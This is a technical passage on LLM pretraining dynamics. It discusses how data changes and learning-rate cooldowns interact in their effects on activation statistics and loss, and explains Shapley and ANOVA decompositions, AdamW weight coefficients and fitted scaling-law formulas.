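They tested the method on Ling-mini, a model with 16.3 billion weights that uses 1.4 billion of them for each token. They ran real cooldowns of 100 billion tokens on the original data, starting at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, and compared them with averages of four checkpoints that spanned 100 billion tokens. The benchmark scores were close at every stage. On this evidence, averaging is a good way to estimate a model's benchmark scores after a cooldown.

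The evidence is less favourable for internals. In another test, Tian and colleagues took a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and trained it in two branches for another 400 billion tokens on a new, higher-quality dataset. One branch had a cooldown, while the other kept a constant learning rate and supplied checkpoints for averaging. The averaged model scored higher on the benchmarks (64.0 versus 62.7), but the cooled model had the lower loss.

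The two models also differed in how they distributed tokens among their experts, the small subnetworks that replace the MLP in most layers of Ling-mini. The model uses each token's activations to choose its experts, so the distribution is close to an internal statistic. The busiest expert in a layer received on average 60% more tokens than the layer's mean in the cooled model and 55% more in the averaged model. The least busy expert received 32% fewer than the mean in the cooled model and 20% fewer in the averaged model. Tian and colleagues give no noise floor for these figures.

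Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a clearer difference between averaging and cooldown. They averaged five checkpoints at a time from the constant-rate run of their 160-million-parameter model. The averaged models had a higher loss than the cooled ones at full precision, but a lower loss than all of them after quantization to 3 bits. Averaging therefore reproduced part of the gain from a cooldown but not its effect on quantization.

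An averaged checkpoint can also be expected to have different activations from a real cooldown, because averaging can shrink the weights, and possibly the activations, in a single step. The average of several weight vectors is never longer than their average length, and it is shorter if they point in different directions. In a real cooldown, weight decay and new gradients act over thousands of steps. An averaged checkpoint is useful for deciding where a cooldown branch might be worth running. Using it in place of the branch would require checking, with at least one real cooldown from the same run, that the statistic responds in the same way.

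### Changing the data and the learning rate separately

No published study appears to have trained models on all four combinations of two data mixtures and two learning-rate schedules and measured activations in each. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a cosine schedule with a constant rate followed by a cooldown, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training, but it measures benchmark scores instead of activations. The cooldown with curated data gave the best score, 38.1. With the cosine schedule, adding curated data slightly lowered the score, so the effect of the data seems to depend on the schedule. The model's developers suggest that the low learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule limited how much the model could adapt, but had not tested this.

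*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) is a much larger study and also includes diagnostics of how models assign tokens to experts. It covers 64 configurations that differ in size, number of experts and number of languages in the data, from 1 to 200. Cooling each one down after five to seven different amounts of training gave 400 finished models. These models vary in data and length of training, but all of them had a cooldown, so comparing them does not show what the cooldown did.

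The runs by Tian and colleagues come close to the missing experiment. They include a constant-rate run on the original data, a cooldown on the original data from 10 trillion tokens, and branches on new data with and without a cooldown from 10.2 trillion. The cooldowns have different lengths, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and the model trained on 200 billion tokens of longer texts between the two starting points. Passing one fixed set of documents through these checkpoints would still give a first estimate of how the new data and the cooldown each affect the activations, without new training. A proper test would start all four branches from the same checkpoint and run them for the same number of steps.

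## Dividing a change between drivers that interact

Four branches from a shared checkpoint can show that two drivers interact, but they don't settle how to divide the joint change between them. Suppose the statistic is the median activation size, and it stands at 103 at the branching point. The branches end at these values:

| | Constant learning rate | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 100 | 90 |
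| New data | 94 | 78 |

The branch with nothing changed falls from 103 to 100, so continued training accounts for −3. Relative to that branch, the new data alone lower the median by 6, and the cooldown alone lowers it by 10. If the two effects simply added up, the branch with both changes would end at 84. It ends at 78, and the gap is the interaction:

$$78 - 94 - 90 + 100 = -6.$$

The four parts (−3, −6, −10 and −6) add up to the full change of −25.

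If a researcher introduces the changes one at a time, the effect attributed to each depends on the order. With the data first, the median goes from 100 to 94 to 78, so the data account for −6 and the cooldown for −16. With the cooldown first, it goes from 100 to 90 to 78, so the cooldown accounts for −10 and the data for −12. Both calculations use the same four branches, so more precise measurements would not show that one order is right.

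Both figures for the data are useful. Someone who plans to keep the learning rate constant needs −6, and someone who will lower it anyway needs −12. The difficulty arises only when one number has to represent "the effect of the data".

The interaction also depends on the scale. The new data multiply the median by 0.94 and the cooldown multiplies it by 0.90, so if the effects combined by multiplication, the last branch would end at 84.6. That result would mean no interaction on a logarithmic scale but a small one, +0.6, on the original scale, where adding the effects gives 84. The actual result of 78 is well below both, so the drivers interact on either scale. In closer cases, the choice of scale can determine whether there appears to be an interaction, so researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results.

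### Averaging over the orders

In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) studied a more general form of this problem, which was how to find the parts of a system that had caused a shift in some outcome, such as a retailer's average stock. Their method replaces the old parts with the new ones, one at a time, and records how far each replacement moves the outcome. Since the result depends on the order, they average each part's effect over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, used in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members.

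Let $v(S)$ be the change in the statistic when a researcher changes only the drivers in the set $S$. With $n$ drivers, the share of driver $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the drivers in $S$ come before $j$. With two drivers there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

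$$\phi_{\text{data}} = \tfrac12(94-100) + \tfrac12(78-90) = -9,$$
$$\phi_{\text{rate}} = \tfrac12(90-100) + \tfrac12(78-94) = -13.$$

Each driver's share is its own effect plus half of the interaction. The shares add up to −22, the whole difference between the unchanged branch and the branch with both changes.

The Shapley value is the only division that meets the following four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two drivers that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares. A driver that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing. If the outcome is the sum of two quantities, a driver's share of the outcome is its share of the first quantity plus its share of the second. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same properties to divide a change in a model's performance among shifts in its data.

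These are fairness conditions and contain no information about how a network works. Three very different sets of branches show what the shares leave out. In each set, the unchanged branch ends at 100 and the branch with both changes ends at 78.

| New data alone | Cooldown alone | Interaction | Share of data | Share of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 87 | 0 | −9 | −13 |
| 94 | 90 | −6 | −9 | −13 |
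| 104 | 100 | −26 | −9 | −13 |

In the top row, the drivers act independently. In the bottom row, the new data alone raise the median and the cooldown alone does nothing, so the median falls only when the two are combined. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell the three cases apart, and in two of them would be wrong about the effect of the new data at a constant learning rate. A Shapley share is therefore a convention for dividing up the change and doesn't describe a mechanism, though it can help researchers decide which of many drivers to examine first.

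The shares also depend on what counts as a driver. The example treats continued training as a baseline and gives it −3. A researcher could instead treat it as a third driver, because neither new data nor a cooldown has any effect without training steps. Applied to the same branches, the formula then gives −13 to continued training, −5 to the data and −7 to the rate. These still add up to −25, but the share of continued training is more than four times as large.

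Budhathoki and colleagues mostly had to work without experiments. In one case they used US census records of 30,718 people to divide the income difference between men and women among its drivers. They assumed that education affects occupation and that both affect income, and estimated these relationships separately for men and women. They attributed nearly all of the difference to how occupation depends on education. These shares rely on the assumed causal graph, and they say the method's robustness to a wrong graph needs more research. With branches, a researcher sets the drivers directly and measures every combination, so the division needs no such graph.

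### Reporting the interaction separately

Analysis of variance keeps the interaction as a term of its own. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, describe two versions. One starts from a chosen setting, called the anchor. With the unchanged branch as the anchor, its terms are the −6, −10 and −6 found above. The other, functional analysis of variance, starts from the average over all settings, which is 90.5 in the example. Let $d$ be −1 for the old data and 1 for the new, and let $r$ be −1 for the constant rate and 1 for the cooldown. Then all four branches fit

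$$Y = 90.5 - 4.5d - 6.5r - 1.5dr.$$

Switching the data changes $d$ by 2, which lowers the median by 9 on average, and switching the rate lowers it by 13 on average. These main effects equal the Shapley shares because both methods average each driver's effect over the two settings of the other. The equation also includes the interaction term $-1.5dr$, so we can recover every branch's median from it, which we can't do from the two Shapley shares alone.

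The main effect of the new data is its average effect when the model is equally likely to get a cooldown or not, which here is $0.5\times(-6) + 0.5\times(-12) = -9$. If nine models in ten get a cooldown, the average becomes $0.1\times(-6) + 0.9\times(-12) = -11.4$. A main effect therefore depends partly on the mix of settings, and should not be applied to a different mix without also using the interaction.

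Functional analysis of variance can also divide the variance across the four branches. The squared coefficients are 20.25 for the data, 42.25 for the rate and 2.25 for the interaction, so the interaction accounts for 3.5% of the variance. Yet it makes up 6 of the 22 points (27%) between the unchanged branch and the one with both changes, and it doubles the effect of the data. Squaring reduces the relative size of small terms, so a low share of the variance is a poor reason to ignore an interaction.

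A driver can affect every outcome and still show no effect on average. Gao and Zhao give the example of an outcome that is the product of two causes, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Changing either cause reverses the outcome's sign, but someone who records only one cause will find no relation between it and the outcome. Similarly, a survey of finished models that recorded the data mixture but not the learning-rate schedule could find no effect of the mixture, even if the mixture strongly affected every model.

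The standard form of the method assumes that the drivers vary independently. Branches can be designed to guarantee this, but a collection of public models usually can't guarantee it, because developers tend to introduce new data and a cooldown together. The choice of drivers also matters. Gao and Zhao describe two identical videos, one an unauthorised copy of the other, and argue that all the credit should go to the original. Listing the learning rate and the weight norm as separate drivers would raise the same problem, because the norm partly depends on the rate.

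Chance affects the interaction most. If each branch's result varies independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard deviation is $\sigma$ for a main effect or Shapley share, $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ for a single effect, and $2\sigma$ for the interaction. With $\sigma = 3$, the interaction of −6 is only one standard deviation from zero. Averaging nine runs of each branch, 36 runs in all, would reduce its standard deviation from 6 to 2. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that noise also gives a share to parts that have not changed, and they test for a change before computing any shares.

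### More than two drivers

With a third driver, such as weight decay, there are three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, which is the part of the joint change that the single effects and pairs leave unexplained. As *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains, dividing each term equally among the drivers involved gives Shapley values. With $\Delta$ for the terms measured from the unchanged branch, the share of driver $A$ is

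$$\phi_A = \Delta_A + \tfrac12\Delta_{AB} + \tfrac12\Delta_{AC} + \tfrac13\Delta_{ABC}.$$

With $p$ drivers, the decomposition has $2^p$ terms, one for each subset of drivers (*Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, 2022). Ten drivers with two settings each need 1,024 runs, one for each combination of settings. Averaging over the orders in which the drivers are changed requires no extra runs, because all 3.6 million orders use the same 1,024 combinations.

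For ten drivers, estimating only single effects and pairwise interactions reduces the number of runs to 56, but assumes that interactions among three or more drivers are negligible. Sampling 20 random orderings of the drivers takes at most 182 runs and gives approximate Shapley shares, but leaves most of the interactions unmeasured. For pretraining runs that need a lot of compute, it is probably better to choose two or three drivers that could plausibly explain the change and run all of their combinations.

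### When the learning rate reverses the effect of the data

There is good evidence that data and learning rate can interact strongly, although it concerns loss and not activations. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs with two models. One has 630 million weights and trained on about 200 billion tokens of web text before continuing for 21 billion more. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion weights, which sends each token through 8 of the 64 experts in a layer. It trained on about 40 billion tokens before continuing for 4 or 10 billion more. Both models kept a constant learning rate from the end of warmup until the continuation.

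The continuation added a limited amount of mathematical text. Within each comparison, every run used the same total number of tokens and the same number of mathematical tokens, so the data schedules differed only in when the mathematics appeared. When mathematics made up 10% of the tokens, for example, the experimenters could fill the last 1,000 of the smaller model's 10,000 steps with mathematics alone, or make the last 5,000 steps 20% mathematics. They tested each data schedule with a constant learning rate and with one that fell linearly to 2% of its peak over the whole continuation.

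Changing only the learning-rate schedule reversed the ranking of the data schedules. With a constant rate, the smaller model had the lowest loss on held-out mathematics when all the mathematical text came at the end, for all three budgets (10%, 25% and 48% of the tokens). With the falling rate, mixing was better. At that rate and the 10% budget, the loss was 1.611 when mathematics made up 20% of the last 5,000 steps and 1.679 when it all came at the end.

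The reported losses and differences are enough to fill in all four cells of a two-by-two comparison for the mixture-of-experts model. This model's continuation was 4 billion tokens, a quarter of them mathematics.

| | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics mixed in evenly | 1.6370 | 1.6349 |
| Mathematics all at the end | 1.6176 | 1.7338 |

Moving the mathematics to the end lowered the loss by 0.019 at the constant rate and raised it by 0.099 at the falling rate, so the interaction is 0.118. When the experimenters repeated a related run twice on different text, the losses were 1.6486, 1.6531 and 1.6497. Chance cannot plausibly explain an interaction of this size, though it could explain the difference of 0.002 in the top row. Starting from two earlier checkpoints gave interactions of 0.131 and 0.119, but all three checkpoints come from one pretraining run, so these results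 don't show how much the interaction varies between pretraining runs.

Shapley shares would be misleading here because only the combination of the two changes was harmful. Moving the mathematics to the end helped by itself, and the falling learning rate alone made almost no difference. Yet the formula divides the 0.097 rise in loss from the top left cell to the bottom right into 0.040 for the timing of the data and 0.057 for the learning rate, as if both changes did harm.

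Results also depend on when the learning rate begins to fall. The experimenters ran 19 sweeps in which they kept the data schedule fixed and varied the step at which the fall began. The best results always came from a fall over the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics. For the smaller model with all the mathematics in the last 1,000 steps, a fall over the final 400 gave a loss of 1.516, compared with 1.542 at a constant rate. The same data schedule does poorly when the rate begins to fall early.

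All of these branches restarted with the optimizer's running averages empty. Because this was the same for every branch, the restart alone can't explain the differences between them, though restoring the averages might change the results somewhat.

The study also includes some evidence about internals, from how the mixture-of-experts model distributes tokens. An abrupt switch to mathematical text caused a spike in the imbalance between experts that lasted about 80 steps, while a gradual introduction caused no comparable spike. Both runs used the same constant learning rate, so the data schedule caused this difference. In another comparison, the order of the experts from busiest to least busy changed more in one run than in the other, but those runs differed in both data and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

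### A quadratic model of the reversal

The experimenters explain the reversal with a simplified model of training. Some features matter only for mathematics, and only mathematical text corrects errors in them. Random noise in the gradients disturbs these features throughout training, even while the model reads web text. Let $m_t$ be the fraction of mathematical text at time $t$, and let

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta_t\, m_t\, dt$$

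be the total learning rate applied to mathematical text after time $s$. If the loss rises quadratically with the error in a feature, with curvature $q$, the expected loss at the end from that feature is

$$\frac q2\left[\theta_0^2\, e^{-2qR(0)} + k\int_0^T \eta_s^2\, e^{-2qR(s)}\,ds\right].$$

The starting error is $\theta_0$, and $k$ sets the strength of the noise. The term with $\theta_0$ is the part of the starting error that training has not yet corrected. The integral adds up the noise that entered at each time $s$ and that later mathematical text has not removed.

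At a constant rate, $R(0)$ depends only on the amount of mathematical text, so the timing of that text does not affect how much of the starting error remains. The best place for it is still the end, because nearly all of the noise has entered by then and the text can remove more of it.

A falling learning rate adds a disadvantage to delaying the mathematics. In the runs with a 10% budget, mathematics in the last 1,000 steps would get an average learning rate of about 7% of the peak. Spreading it over the last 5,000 steps would raise that to about 27% and remove more of the starting error. The study proves that, in this model, putting all the mathematics at the end is no longer optimal if the rate falls linearly to less than about 63% of its peak and the budget is small enough. If the rate falls to 2% of its peak, any budget up to about 62% of the tokens is small enough, which includes all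 the budgets tested.

The interaction arises because the learning rate multiplies the data in $R(s)$. This is a plausible explanation for the measured reversal, but the model uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. The real runs used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1.

### How AdamW combines the updates

AdamW adds another source of interaction, because each update shrinks again under all later weight decay. Let $u_i$ be the preconditioned gradient step at step $i$. After two steps, the weight is

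$$w_2 = (1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)w_0 - (1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1u_1 - \eta_2u_2.$$

The first update has shrunk by the factor $1-\eta_2\lambda$, and the second has not shrunk yet. Repeating this for $T$ steps gives

$$w_T = w_0\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_iu_i, \qquad a_i = \eta_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The coefficient $a_i$ depends on the learning rate at step $i$, on every later learning rate and on $\lambda$. The coefficients $c_i = \lambda a_i$ and the product in front of $w_0$ add up to 1, so the final weight is an average of the starting weight and the values $-u_i/\lambda$, each with its own coefficient.

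With the OLMo settings, a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights from the branching point make up 55% of the average after a branch of 20,000 steps at a constant rate, and the updates made in the branch make up 45%. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the old weights make up 74% and the new updates 26%. A cooldown therefore reduces the effect of new data in two ways, by making their updates smaller and by preserving more of the old weights.

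In the invented example, the cooldown doubled the effect of the new data from −6 to −12. If only the coefficients mattered, the cooldown should have shrunk the effect. An explanation would need something else, such as activations that respond nonlinearly to the weights, or updates that themselves change under a cooldown.

Without weight decay, $a_i$ is $\eta_i$. The learning rate still controls how much each piece of data contributes, but later steps no longer shrink earlier updates. So the effect of data order can depend on the learning rate and weight decay together, and testing them separately might not reveal this.

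### Using the coefficients to place data

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* tests how well these coefficients predict re-evaluation curves, which plot a finished model's loss on its training text in the order it was trained on. A dip in a curve marks batches that the model fits especially well. The study covers about 600 curves, from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights.

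The coefficients alone did not match the curves, because early updates had less influence than their coefficients suggested. The experimenters therefore predicted the shape, after rescaling, as

$$1 - c(x)^{p}\,x^{m},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed and $c(x)$ is the coefficient at that point. They set $p$ to 0.5 and estimated $m$ from small models. The factor $x^m$ reduces the influence of early batches. Their explanation is that the weights that suit a particular batch change as training continues, so an early update can lose its usefulness even if weight decay has hardly shrunk it. The predicted and measured shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 across model sizes.

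The same correction may matter for the reversal described above. In the 630-million-weight model under the falling rate, the AdamW coefficients are largest at the start of the continuation and then fall. If they alone determined the result, mixing in the mathematics from the first step should have been the best of the tested schedules. With the 10% budget, that schedule gave a loss of 1.620, slightly worse than the 1.611 from starting halfway. Early mathematical text seems to have lost some of its effect during later training, as $x^m$ would predict.

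To test whether the curves can guide where to place data, the experimenters trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens. Five billion of those tokens came from a mixture with more code, and the experimenters inserted them into a different tenth of the training run each time, under three learning-rate schedules. For every schedule, the loss on the code-rich mixture was lowest when its tokens came where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. In a run whose learning rate dropped sharply 70% of the way through, that point came before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards.

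The curves are less useful for choosing between schedules, because their absolute heights did not consistently predict results across schedules. Because the curves measure loss, a batch could also change the median activation without producing a dip.

A second test continued training a 3.9-billion-weight model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. At all three learning rates tested, placing 1.3 billion tokens of text with extra mathematics halfway through the continuation, near the bottom of the curve, gave better results than placing them at the end. But at the highest rate, even the halfway placement left the model worse than before the continuation.

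The paper uses the coefficients to explain why adding mathematics problems during a final phase of training helped the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-weight version. The larger model's learning rate fell from $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero over about three steps. With weight decay of 0.1, the coefficients of those steps would add up to about one ten-millionth, so the final data could hardly have changed the weights. This is a convincing reason to expect the data to have no effect, but the experimenters did not retrain the model with a higher rate. The larger model may also have had less to gain from the extra problems.

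## Fitting a formula to the whole training curve

Branches show the effect of a driver only at the settings that someone has run. A formula fitted to whole training curves could predict the effect at other settings, such as a longer cooldown, and could split a change into parts due to the learning rate and the data. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue et al., 2025) presents a formula that does both, but for loss rather than activations. It covers continual pre-training, in which a model trained on general text is trained further on a more specialised dataset.

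### Two sums over the learning rate

The formula extends an earlier one for training on unchanged data. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, write the loss as

$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. The forward area $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. The annealing area $S_2$ measures how much the rate has fallen ("annealing" means lowering it), with a delay:

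$$m_i = \mu\, m_{i-1} + (\eta_{i-1}-\eta_i), \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{t} m_i.$$

The quantity $m_i$ is a running sum of past decreases in the learning rate, in which older decreases count less. The factor $\mu$, usually 0.999, sets how slowly their contribution shrinks. Tissue and colleagues write this factor as $\lambda$, but it is unrelated to weight decay.

Suppose the rate drops once, by $d$, and then stays at its new value. The memory is $d$ at the step of the drop, $\mu d$ at the next step, $\mu^2 d$ at the one after, and so on. After $n$ steps, the annealing area is

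$$S_2 = d\,(1+\mu+\dots+\mu^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-\mu^n}{1-\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.999$, this gives about $95d$ after 100 steps, $632d$ after 1,000 and $950d$ after 3,000, with a limit of $1{,}000d$. The learning rate changes in a single step, but less than a tenth of the predicted effect appears within 100 steps.

Tissue and colleagues included a delay in the formula because they had observed one in training. When they lowered the learning rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They suspected that AdamW's running average of squared gradients caused the delay, but making that average much longer did not change it. They have not found the cause, so $S_2$ describes the delay without explaining it.

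For a model with 594 million weights, excluding embeddings, their fitted law was

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

Suppose this model trains for 20,000 steps at a rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, so that $S_1 = 4$, and the rate then drops to a tenth of that. Over the next 1,000 steps, the $S_2$ term lowers the loss by 0.047 nats. But $S_1$ grows by only 0.02 instead of 0.2, which leaves the loss 0.005 nats higher than if the rate had stayed the same. The net effect of the drop is to lower the loss by about 0.042 nats. So even when the data doesn't change, the learning rate affects the loss through two terms.

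Tissue and colleagues fitted the law to runs of 20,000 steps with a constant learning rate and a cosine schedule. They then used it to predict the loss in runs of 60,000 steps under other schedules, including one in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell. The average error was about 0.2%.

### Adding a change of data

Wang and colleagues add a term for the move to new data. At step $t$ of the continued training, the loss is

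$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1^{\text{pt}}+S_1^{\text{cpt}})^{-\alpha} - C_1S_2^{\text{pt}} - C_2S_2^{\text{cpt}} + B\left[1-(1+E\,S_1^{\text{cpt}})^{-\beta}\right].$$

The superscripts pt and cpt mark the parts of each area that built up during the original pretraining and the continued training. $C_1$ and $C_2$ give the fall in loss per unit of annealing area in each phase. The last term, the distribution shift, starts at zero when the data change and approaches $B$ at a speed controlled by $E$ and $\beta$. The constants are fitted separately for each kind of test text. $B$ is positive for the old kind of text, on which the model gets worse, and negative for the new kind.

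Wang and colleagues arrived at the formula by comparing each run with two reference curves, which they call "hidden" because continual pre-training doesn't normally produce them. For the first, they kept training the model on the old data with the learning-rate schedule of the continued phase, which is the same as a control branch. For the second, they trained a model from scratch on the new data, with the same schedule and settings as the run being studied. The loss in continual pre-training moved away from the old-data curve towards the new-data curve.

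The distribution shift is the gap between the actual run and the old-data curve. Wang and colleagues switched the data at several points in pretraining with a constant learning rate, and found that the gap grew in nearly the same way each time. The gap was smaller in runs with lower learning rates, so they made it depend in their formula on the forward area instead of the number of steps.

Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with cosine and warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedules. The main model had 106 million weights, and others had 594 million and 1.7 billion, all excluding embeddings. The old data were FineWeb, a web corpus. The new data were usually Knowledge-Pile, a collection of knowledge-rich text, but one set of runs used Pile-of-Law, a legal corpus. For the main comparison, the formula accounted for 99.44% of the variation in loss on FineWeb and 99.93% on Knowledge-Pile.

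They also predicted the loss under two schedules left out of the fit. In one, the continued phase started at the low learning rate where pretraining had ended. In the other, the rate first climbed back to 10% of its peak and then followed a cosine to zero. The predicted curves lie close to the measured ones in their plots, but they report no error figure, so these predictions are harder to judge than the one for unchanged data, for which they report 0.2%.

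### How separate the two parts are

Wang and colleagues say their method decouples the effects of the data and the learning rate. The formula has separate terms, but the distribution-shift term also depends on the learning rate through the forward area, $S_1^{\text{cpt}}$. A cooldown reduces this area and therefore the shift.

Suppose the continued phase lasts 10,000 steps. At a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ its forward area is 2, and with a linear cooldown to zero it is 1. With the invented values $B = 0.3$, $E = 100$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the new data raise the loss on old text by 0.239 at the constant rate and by 0.225 with the cooldown. The effect of the data depends on the learning-rate schedule, so the two interact.

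The annealing term can add to the interaction. Writing $\Delta(S)$ for the shift at forward area $S$, the interaction for the four combinations of old or new data with a constant rate or a cooldown is

$$\Delta(S_{\text{cooldown}}) - \Delta(S_{\text{constant}}) - (C_2-C_1)\,S_2^{\text{cpt}}.$$

It is zero only if the shift doesn't depend on the forward area and $C_1 = C_2$, or if the two parts cancel. Wang and colleagues allow $C_1$ and $C_2$ to differ because the data can change how much a falling learning rate helps. In one of their fits for loss on FineWeb, $C_1$ was 0.280, and $C_2$ was 0.263 when the continued phase used only new data. Over the 10,000-step cooldown, this difference changes the loss by only 0.003 nats, which is less than 0.2% of a loss of about 3, so fitting error alone could produce a difference of this size.

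In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, mathematics placed at the end did poorly under a falling rate, and a small forward area is one way to describe why. Lowering the rate also helps, through $S_2$, so the net effect can go either way. When the rate began to fall as the mathematics arrived, the 630-million-weight model ended with a lower loss on mathematics than at a constant rate, for all three mathematics budgets. The mixture-of-experts model ended with a higher loss in all three of its main settings.

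In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) independently tested this kind of formula. They trained a language model on text and then introduced images, either in web documents that mix text and images or as captioned images. The learning rate stayed constant. For the mixed documents, the shift again hardly depended on when the new data arrived. The formula predicted held-out runs with a typical error of 0.003 nats on mixed documents and 0.0015 nats on text.

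For captions, however, they had to change the part of the formula that describes ordinary learning. Wang and colleagues count old and new training equally in $S_1^{\text{pt}}+S_1^{\text{cpt}}$, but in the fit for captions, a text token counted as only 0.013 of a caption token. So 32,000 steps of text pretraining lowered the caption loss as much as about 400 steps of training on captions. The formula also did not fit the text loss when the new data contained no text. In a model with about a billion weights, the text loss was 3.16 when captions made up 78% of the tokens in the final phase and 5.85 when they made up all of them.

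When Liew and colleagues extended the law to a falling learning rate, they too needed an annealing term that depends on the data mixture. The falling rate lowered the loss on captions slightly less when captions made up a larger share of the data.

### Why one curve is not enough

In a single run where the data change just as the learning rate starts to fall, the annealing area and the shift both start at zero at the same step and then grow, and both terms lower the loss on the new kind of text. A fitting program can estimate them separately because they have different shapes, unlike the two drivers in the regression, which were identical at every checkpoint. But how the program divides the drop in loss between them depends entirely on the assumed shapes.

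Runs with different schedules provide better evidence. If the learning rate stays constant after the data change, $S_2^{\text{cpt}}$ is zero and the run shows the effect of the shift alone. A second run, with a cooldown on the old data, isolates the effect of annealing. Estimating $C_2$, or testing whether it equals $C_1$, requires a third run with both changes.

The assumed shapes matter because different ones can fit almost equally well. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, use another annealing term. After one drop of size $d$ to a new rate $\eta'$, it lowers the loss by

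$$b\,d\left[1-(1+c\,n\,\eta'^{\,1-\gamma})^{-\delta}\right]$$

after $n$ steps, where $b$, $c$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants. This effect approaches its limit as a power law, at a speed that can depend on the new rate. With $S_2$, the approach is exponential and has the same speed at every rate. Luo and colleagues also predicted unseen schedules accurately, after fitting their law to at most three runs. If a change of data also acts slowly, the two laws could assign different shares of the same late fall in loss to the learning rate.

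Wang and colleagues compared four versions of their annealing term, which all accounted for between 99.4% and 99.6% of the variation in loss on FineWeb. However, the versions make different predictions when the learning rate is zero. If the learning rate drops from $2\times10^{-4}$ to zero in a single step, the weights stop moving and the loss cannot change. The original $S_2$ still keeps growing towards 0.2, and with the constants from the 594-million-weight model, the predicted loss falls by a further 0.08 nats. Two of the other versions remove this error by multiplying each step's contribution by a power of the learning rate, although the fit alone gives little reason to prefer them.

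Individual constants can also be unreliable even when the curve fits well. Liew and colleagues model the shift's dependence on $R$, the share of image data in the mixture, as $kR/(kR+1-R)$. For mixed documents, they obtained $k = 36$ from the full law and 22.7 from a fit to the size of the shift alone. At $R = 0.5$, these give 0.97 and 0.96, although the first $k$ is more than 50% larger. For another loss model, *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that some estimates were "unreliable even when the overall fit is good" because the constants entered the formula as a product. The paper estimates those constants in separate fits instead.

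A term may not measure what its name suggests, either. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the kind of run needed to pin down each constant in a formula with a separate overfitting term. That term requires runs with little data and runs that repeat the data, at several model sizes. In a fit to an existing dataset of training runs, the overfitting term behaved like a second power law in the amount of data. It supplied 64% of a rescaled measure of the excess loss at the centre of the range, but that share should not be read as the amount of overfitting. Similarly, a "distribution shift" term could absorb part of the effect of the learning rate.

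The problem is greater for released models whose history is unknown. Wang and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on legal text. Since they didn't know its pretraining schedule, they fitted $S_1^{\text{pt}}$ as another free constant, assumed that the learning rate had ended at zero, and used a public web corpus as a stand-in for the original data. The formula still predicted later losses well, which is useful for planning a run. But errors in these assumptions could change the estimated effects of the data and the learning rate without making the predictions worse.

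### What activations would require

No published study appears to have fitted an activation statistic with separate terms for the data and the learning rate. The closest work is the five-parameter curve for massive activations, which fitted the model of McClendon and colleagues closely but does not show what caused the changes. The adaptation described here is untested.

It would start with the reference runs. For each learning-rate schedule, a researcher would train one branch on the old data and one on the new data. The effect of the data is then the gap

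$$G(t) = \ln Y_{\text{new}}(t) - \ln Y_{\text{old}}(t),$$

where $Y$ might be the median activation size. The logarithm turns the gap into a proportional change. Because this uses a measured control curve, it needs no formula for how the statistic would have changed anyway.

The next step would be to plot the gap against the forward area of the branch. If the data effect follows the pattern Wang and colleagues found for loss, the curves for different schedules should coincide. For example, the median might be 10% lower with new data when the forward area reaches 1, whether the learning rate is constant or falling. If it is 10% lower under one schedule and 18% lower under the other, and the difference exceeds the noise floor, the forward area doesn't capture the whole interaction. A formula with one shift term for all schedules would then divide the change incorrectly among its causes.

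Any formula fitted to these gaps needs a reason for its shape. For loss, theory provides some support. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a formula for the whole loss curve under any learning-rate schedule, in a simplified model trained by stochastic gradient descent. The same form also fit the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion weights. Luo and colleagues based their formula on experiments. They followed a schedule up to some step, then held the learning rate constant, and repeated this from later steps to measure how much each further drop in the rate lowered the loss. The same set of runs could show how quickly an activation responds to a drop in the rate.

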